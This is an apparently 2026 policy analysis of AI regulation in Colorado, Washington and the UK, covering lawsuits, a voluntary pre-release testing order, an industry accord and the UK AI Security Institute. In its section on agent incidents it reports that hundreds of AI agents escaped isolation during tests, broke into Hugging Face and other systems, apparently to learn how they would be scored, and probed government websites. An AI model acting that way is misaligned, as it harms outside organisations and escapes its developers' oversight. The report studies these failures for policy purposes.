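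Colorado's law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block it. Musk had supported California's SB 1047, which raised different issues. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to redesign its Grok model to reflect the state's view of fairness. It also objected that the disclosure duties were compelled speech.

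xAI's other main argument concerned trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce excessively. Under one test, a judge weighs the burden against the law's local benefits. xAI complained that Colorado's law could reach a system built and run elsewhere if it affected a single Colorado resident.

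The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law covered unintended differences between groups, which the department said developers could prevent only by discriminating on the basis of race, sex or religion. The department also objected to the law's exemption for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

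The first claim depends on how a developer would comply. A company might reduce a disparity by removing irrelevant information, such as an applicant's postcode, without treating anyone differently because of race. The objection to the exemption doesn't depend on how developers comply, because it concerns what the law itself permitted. Neither claim would help much against SB 53 or its successors, which contain no comparable duty on discrimination. xAI's arguments about compelled disclosure and interstate commerce could threaten those laws more.

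On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung put enforcement of Colorado's AI law on hold at the request of both sides. He did not rule the law unconstitutional. Colorado's attorney general would not enforce it until 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI's deadline for making that request was 28 days after the state adopted rules under the law or passed a replacement, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

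Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement on 14 May that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives the new effective date as 1 January 2027. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also thought some or all of xAI's claims might become moot, because the new law removed many of the provisions at issue in the lawsuit.

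Federal pressure was only one reason for the retreat. A task force that Polis convened had already drafted changes, and so had the original law's sponsor. Polis had also supported the proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Many legislators had their own reasons to change the 2024 law, though the lawsuit probably made it harder for them to keep it unchanged.

The administration kept using Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example after the state had repealed it. The FTC's draft statement, published in July, specifically mentioned the ban, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

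### The first court rulings

The ruling most relevant to the frontier laws came in another xAI case, filed in December 2025 to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The refusal was an early sign that a state can make AI developers disclose information, but it did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. SB 53 also differs from AB 2013 in that it requires information about safety practices instead of training data.

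xAI lost a similar request in Minnesota, where it wanted to stop a ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. The judge found that "the balance of equities weighs heavily in favor of the state", meaning that blocking the ban would do more harm than leaving it in force, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That reasoning depended on the harm done by sexualised images, so it offers little guidance on a law about catastrophic risk.

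At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the Justice Department's task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

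## April to October 2026: Washington accepts testing but keeps it voluntary

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic restricted who could use it. The company said the model had already found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Criminals with such a model could prepare attacks much faster, but a bank or hospital that got it first could repair its systems before the attacks began.

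This danger met the administration's standard of evidence. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CAISI, the federal model-testing centre, to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Software flaws are easy to demonstrate because a program's maintainers can check that they are real. Even an official who dismissed predictions about AI escaping human control could want to know what Mythos could do to the banking system.

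OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI for voluntary testing, according to Mondaq. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported that Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to models for national security purposes. After Mythos, the White House had to decide whether to turn these arrangements into a formal system, and whether developers could refuse to join.

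### From 90 days to 30

Press reports described an early draft of the executive order as mandatory. The version ready for signature in May was largely voluntary, but it would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

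The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May. Trump rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, who had led the administration's attacks on Anthropic in 2025, objected to it. The stated worry was that the order would make American companies less competitive. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. It cut the review to a maximum of 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials to be consulted.

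To give a model to selected banks on 1 September, a developer would have needed a testable version by 3 June under a full 90-day review, but needs one only by 2 August under a 30-day review. Developers usually keep improving a model in the last months before release, so the longer period would have delayed many releases or left the government testing an unfinished version.

Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now take part without postponing a release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He had a point. In a voluntary scheme, a company that accepts a three-month delay gives an advantage to any rival that refuses, so a shorter review might lead to more testing. But the order sets only a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model for three days would also be taking part.

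Accepting review puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only because its rivals can refuse. If the law required the same review of every developer, no American company could gain on another by skipping it, although foreign developers still might. The White House instead addressed the disadvantage by shortening the review, and kept participation optional.

### How the testing scheme works

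Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework for developers and a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on the model's cyber capabilities, not on training compute, which the EU and California use to identify frontier models.

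If the model is covered, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Officials must protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The developer and the government then choose the partners together. The partner organisations get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those it is meant to help.

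The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, so the public might not get the model until much later. Several accounts, including Mondaq's, instead describe the period as a review before public release. Giving partners the model first makes the scheme partly a way to distribute a defensive tool. The Treasury was also to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate their searches for software flaws and decide which to repair first. Without one, several companies might use their models to find the same flaw while a more serious one went unrepaired.

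The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result, so a developer could learn that the NSA considered its model exceptionally dangerous and still release it on schedule. The order's binding instructions are for federal agencies, which must improve the security of their own computers.

Section 3(c), which rules out licensing, prevents agencies from gradually turning the voluntary review into a condition of release, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

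Trump could probably have imposed a reporting duty without Congress, because the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose one, was still in force. Legal limits may explain why Trump did not create a licensing system by executive order, but they do not explain why he left out a reporting duty.

### Which models are covered

Sacks also wrote that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to new versions of existing models.

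That agreement does not appear in the text of the order, which calls for a threshold rather than a step-change. If the NSA scored models from 0 to 100 and covered anything above 70, Mythos at 75 and its successor at 79 would both be covered. On Sacks's reading, the successor could be exempt because it had improved by only four points. After five such updates, a model would score 95, and the government might not have examined any version since the first.

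A practical reason for Sacks's approach is that the NSA has limited time. Developers release minor updates often, and checking each one could delay work on a really new model. The government could avoid that delay by giving small updates a shorter test instead. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which interpretation officials adopted.

According to CyberScoop, the order gave companies significant influence over which models it would cover. The NSA director formally makes that decision, but companies helped design the framework, and the director decides only if a developer chooses to ask.

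### Reactions to the order

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argued that the order was voluntary in form but built significant institutions. It also called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before deployment. That claim overlooks CAISI's existing agreements, although the NSA's classified tests and the fixed review period were new. Such institutions could make a later law easier to pass, since Congress would be requiring developers to use a system that already existed.

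Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the NSA's role but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He called the order a rehash of earlier ideas, including Biden's 2023 order. Both orders are concerned with cyberattacks but work differently.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
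| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Main dangers covered | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| How it identifies models | Training compute, until officials set another definition | Classified tests of cyber capability |

Under Trump's order, officials can run their own tests on any model the government receives, which gives them better evidence about those models than Biden's order did, but Biden's order provided some evidence about every model above the threshold.

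Some people who usually favour regulation were relieved that the scheme was voluntary. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said a mandatory licensing system would have had "deeply concerning implications". He and Warner feared that the administration might use testing to punish companies for political reasons. Warner gave the example of officials pressing a company to change its products or terms of service to suit the president.

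That is a serious objection to giving this administration more discretion. It also applies to the voluntary scheme, because officials help choose the trusted partners, a valuable position, and a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to refuse a request. A statute could reduce the danger by stating the grounds for decisions and letting companies challenge them in court. The June order expressly creates no enforceable rights against the government.

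### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

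On 4 August officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Large incumbents could discuss the rules with the government while potential competitors did not know the rules. The smaller developers' complaint resembles the administration's own argument in 2025 that AI regulation favoured large incumbents.

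The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might also help an attacker. Those reasons do not justify secrecy about the rest of the framework, such as how a developer applies, how officials choose partners and what happens after a worrying result.

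Secrecy also removes the main sanction in a voluntary scheme, which is bad publicity. Customers and journalists cannot criticise a developer for staying out if they do not know who has joined.

### AI agents enter outside systems

While officials were writing the framework, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools.

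In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

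The three break-ins by Anthropic's models, which the company disclosed at the end of July, had happened in tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that the White House finished its framework only weeks after such breaches. But the framework was designed to tell the government what a model could do if a hostile person used it, and the review takes place shortly before the developer gives the model to partners. The agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, while OpenAI was still testing them, so a developer could follow the June order exactly and still have the same accident.

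Another section of the order touched on attacks by agents, telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This helps little when agents escape from a developer's test, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the developer usually did not intend a break-in.

The incidents also weakened the administration's claim that loss of control was speculative, because hundreds of agents had pursued an aim that their developer had not given them, in systems the developer did not own. The incidents did not show that a model could permanently escape human control or cause mass casualties, and a sceptic could fairly describe them as failures of ordinary computer security.

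These incidents are mixed evidence of how well AI companies police themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found, and both stopped some of their work. But the victim of the largest attack disclosed it before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's earliest incident went undisclosed for more than three months. No federal AI law set a deadline for disclosure for either company.

### Developers call for regulation

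OpenAI had asked for federal rules before the summer's incidents. At about the time Trump signed the June order, it published a blueprint for a national framework to govern the most capable systems. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. On 9 September OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier, went further and called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

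On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If it accelerates, developers and governments will have less time to test each model before the next one arrives. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally.

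Anthropic committed to the first of these steps regardless of what others did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. But Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and plaintiffs soon sued over the companies' alleged plan to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company could avoid this legal risk by slowing down alone, but it may then lose customers. A legal duty on all the companies would avoid much of this difficulty, because none of them would need an agreement with its rivals.

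FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warned that corporations might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that gave them a "moat" against competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing this a year earlier.

The companies' motives do not determine whether the rules would be good policy. OpenAI and Anthropic had also damaged their own reputations by disclosing the incidents.

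### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the calls within days. By 14 September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. Later that month he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. In December the Czech news site iDNES.cz still said he did not share the fear that AI could escape human control (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

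The remark about a strong president, if taken seriously, is an argument for discretion. A president can act faster than Congress and respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw. A statute written in 2024 might well have relied on the wrong measure by 2026. Trump had already shown that he could restrict frontier models when he wanted to. In June, Anthropic cut off access to two of them to comply with a national security order.

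A president can respond only to dangers he knows about. Under the June order, the government learns about a model if its developer chooses to share it, and in the summer officials had no legal right to be told promptly about an incident. Making the president's judgement the main safeguard also makes it easier for an administration to pressure companies for political ends, as Warner and Jain feared.

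Binding rules are also compatible with presidential discretion. For example, a duty to report incidents would have given Trump more information without requiring him to halt anything.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to the White House on 29 September. He and six of them signed a one-page document whose full title, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to share models with the government, did not sign.

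The accord consists of four "layers" of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The accord originally set no dates. Administration officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
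|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
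| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord's promise about unintended access responds directly to the summer's incidents. It covers training as well as use, so the accord applies to activity that the June order missed. The accord also covers biological and chemical dangers, while the order's tests covered only cyber capabilities.

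The accord also requires less of companies in other ways. The company writes the controls, chooses the auditor and receives the report, whereas under the June order a government agency tests the model with its own questions. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, pointed out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass while applying very different standards. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

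The audit resembles the one that Illinois will require from 2028, and it should start about a year earlier. But the accord lacks the Illinois rules on financial ties, publication and penalties. According to Crowell & Moring, California passed laws in the autumn of 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. That process could help companies and officials decide who is qualified.

Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord. A company could withdraw without breaking any law on AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported, but neither phrase has legal meaning here. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

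The FTC could provide some indirect enforcement. It can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a developer that falsely told the public it had been audited might face a deception case. At the end of September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expected it to demand documents and executives' testimony. The firm linked this pressure to the summer's breaches, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

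Ferguson and Trump have both said that the government will enforce existing laws strictly. Those laws work mainly after the fact, by punishing false statements or compensating victims. They do not require a developer to test a model before releasing it or to tell anyone when a test goes wrong.

Crowell & Moring notes that Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. California's legislators later judged that such commitments had produced uneven reporting, which was one reason for SB 53. The new accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check whom. Its December dates make it possible to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to see whether the auditor found anything.

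The signatories accepted in the accord that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This is a notable concession from an administration that had opposed such rules for 20 months, although it does not commit anyone to supporting a bill.

### "Super intelligence" and the new task force

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human abilities. Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so in federal documents the term now includes ordinary software. Officials had 60 days to propose a new definition. Crowell & Moring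 cites a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred the old term and 9% preferred the new one.

The order quickly changed habits inside agencies. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) used internal documents and recordings to report that NASA's leaders were hurrying staff to change the agency's communications and computer systems.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks that Lutnick set in 2025. The list still does not mention models that act against their developers' intentions. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did not need an agreement to do so because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

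On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump said the task force's purpose was to keep America ahead in AI.

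The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a study covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last subject brings into federal policy the danger that the 2025 Action Plan had left off CAISI's list of tests. Baker Botts adds that the task force will consider how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

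Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for developers to alert the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting round a model's safeguards).

The task force had no power to create a reporting duty, though its warning sounded like one, and it did not say how quickly a company must report. According to the White House, participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The December meeting with the accord's signatories produced the dates for audits and board committees, and a joint assurance that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

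## July 2024 to December 2026: the UK promises a law and relies on voluntary testing

The Labour Party won the British general election of 4 July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 Labour had governed for 29 months under two prime ministers and had not introduced a bill to impose such regulation. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had become one of the world's leading government testers of frontier models but still had no legal right to access them.

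### How the bill slipped

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, ministers promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but they left AI out of the list of bills published alongside it. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. Leading developers had already promised to let the institute test their models, and his fairly modest plan was to make those promises legally binding and turn the institute into a public body at arm's length from ministers.

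The Guardian reported in February 2025 that Labour figures had expected the bill before Christmas and now did not expect it before the summer. In June it reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill and wanted a "comprehensive" one that also dealt with AI companies' use of copyrighted work. That bill would have to wait for the next parliamentary session, at least a year away. By the autumn of 2026 that session was well under way, and there was still no bill.

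Ministers meanwhile described a different approach. In a House of Lords exchange on 26 January 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government said existing expert regulators would regulate AI, informed by AISI's findings. A financial regulator can act against a bank that uses a model carelessly, and a medicines regulator can refuse a faulty diagnostic tool, but neither is responsible for how a developer trains a general-purpose model or secures its weights.

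### Washington, growth and copyright

Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers delayed the bill in early 2025 because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A government spokesperson instead said that the government remained committed to legislation, was refining its proposals and would consult the public.

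The timing fits the Guardian's account. Its February report appeared 13 days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, where Britain had also declined to sign the summit declaration. But the sources were anonymous, and one said ministers still had no firm proposals, which would have prevented them from introducing a bill whoever was president.

Growth policy also gave ministers a reason to delay the bill. In January 2025 the government accepted an AI Opportunities Action Plan meant to attract data centres and AI companies. In September, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies promised investments that the government put at £31 billion. Most of the companies ministers wanted to attract were American, so it is hard to separate a wish for investment from a wish to please Washington, though ministers might have delayed the bill for the sake of investment alone.

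Copyright explains the second delay better than American pressure. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they trained on, and held up a wider data bill until June. Kyle put copyright and frontier safety into one bill, which tied a measure aimed at a handful of companies to a dispute involving publishers, musicians and film-makers across the country.

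By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was using copyright as an argument against a frontier bill. He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He also said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit, but may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed.

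Narayan's argument has a larger gap, because a rule about training in Britain does not cover models that companies train in the United States and sell to British users. In Breese's own example, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, then dropped that part of its claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

The autumn of 2026 is a better test of American influence than early 2025. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, openly wanted international rules. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the week the two men met in New York, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If deference to Washington had been the main obstacle, ministers willing to disagree with Trump in public should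 also have been willing to publish a bill, but they published none. However, a law that fines American companies is riskier than a speech, and Britain had just seen how quickly it could lose access to American models. The reporting therefore supports the view that American influence contributed to the first delay, but growth policy, the copyright dispute and ministers' indecision account for much of the later delay.

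### A new name for the institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

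The new wording suited an American administration that associated AI safety with censorship. Nearly four months later, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute and gave it a similar list of dangers to work on.

AISI's work changed less than its new name suggests. It had tested models for weapons and cyber capabilities from the start, and it kept studying loss of control, which was not on Lutnick's list. In 2026 it published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

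### How AISI works without legal powers

AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its access to models still depends on an understanding between the government and the companies.

Once a developer agrees to share a model, usually before release, AISI's researchers test it and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides whether to fix the weaknesses, delay the release or go ahead. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the work helps developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

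Developers that take part get free testing from specialists, some of whom can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. They can also tell customers that a government has examined the model. The voluntary approach helps AISI too, because a company that wants the results may share more than the legal minimum, and researchers can start work without first settling a dispute over what the law allows them to see.

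Voluntary testing works less well when AISI and the developer disagree. Suppose AISI concluded that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the developer thought the risk was acceptable. AISI could warn ministers or publish its findings, but it could not stop the release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of voluntary cooperation, along with the fact that AISI is not guaranteed to see new models before release or hear about incidents.

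ControlAI, which campaigns for mandatory licensing of AI developers, says the government promised, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make AISI a statutory body. That change alone would make AISI harder for a future minister to close, but AISI still couldn't demand access to a model unless Parliament gave it that power.

A statute might make AISI more answerable to Parliament. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry and waited almost two months for a response, according to a letter Parliament published. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away.

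### Who kept new models from AISI

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials found a way round the models' safeguards. Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting.

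On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. AISI did not get the model before release, which ITPro describes as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Minval Politika reports that only vetted American organisations received early access, and that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the White House had asked for this.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) treated the decision as Anthropic's own. At that point the problem affected one model from one company. A government spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

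In late September, Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. The stated aim was to ensure that American models were secure before allies received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

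In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine, which reported the speech, added that the Trump administration had previously blocked any testing body outside the United States from accessing such models.

The claim that Washington blocked all foreign testers goes further than the confirmed facts and seems to merge two episodes. The request Bloomberg reported went to two companies and would have delayed only AISI's access, until an American review was over. The June restrictions were much broader and had legal force, but they applied to two models and were temporary.

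| When in 2026 | What was out of reach | Who was responsible | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals | US government, through export restrictions | Strong: both governments dealt with it openly |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1, for AISI before release | Anthropic; an American request was suspected | Strong on the decision, weak on the reason |
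| Late September | New OpenAI and Anthropic models, for AISI until a US review | Trump administration, by request | Good: a British official confirmed it |
| By 12 October | AISI was testing frontier models again | Not explained in public | Good: a minister announced it |

Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the September request had lapsed, because the reports do not name Google as one of the companies that received it. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* provides stronger evidence, reporting that AISI once again had access to major American models before release. By the end of November, AISI had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Washington may have dropped its demand for a first look, or it may have finished its reviews and kept the demand for later models.

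British ministers played the episode down. When Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

A law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, so a developer that refused for its own reasons would lose British customers. But if the US government forbade a developer to share its model with AISI, the developer would probably comply and stay out of the British market.

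### Two committees ask for a law

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill, a statutory oversight body and a legal basis for AISI. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the government promised none of these in its reply and said ministers would keep the existing framework under review.

More than 70 MPs and peers went further that month and asked Burnham to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government said this was not the right approach. Rejecting a ban on a hypothetical system is easier than answering the narrower question, in another letter published by the UK Parliament, of whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

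On 18 November, the business committee, seven of whose eleven members belong to the governing party, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. SCL summarises the committee's recommendations to ministers on those gaps.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
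| No legal power to see models | Independent evaluators get meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | A regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Safeguards apply during development, and a regulator can pause high-risk training or testing |
| No required safety evidence before release | Independent experts scrutinise an assessment before a high-risk system is deployed, and the developer repeats it after major changes |
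| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop | A regulator can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger protection before a developer publishes such a model |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The law makes clear who is responsible along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff have protected channels for raising concerns |

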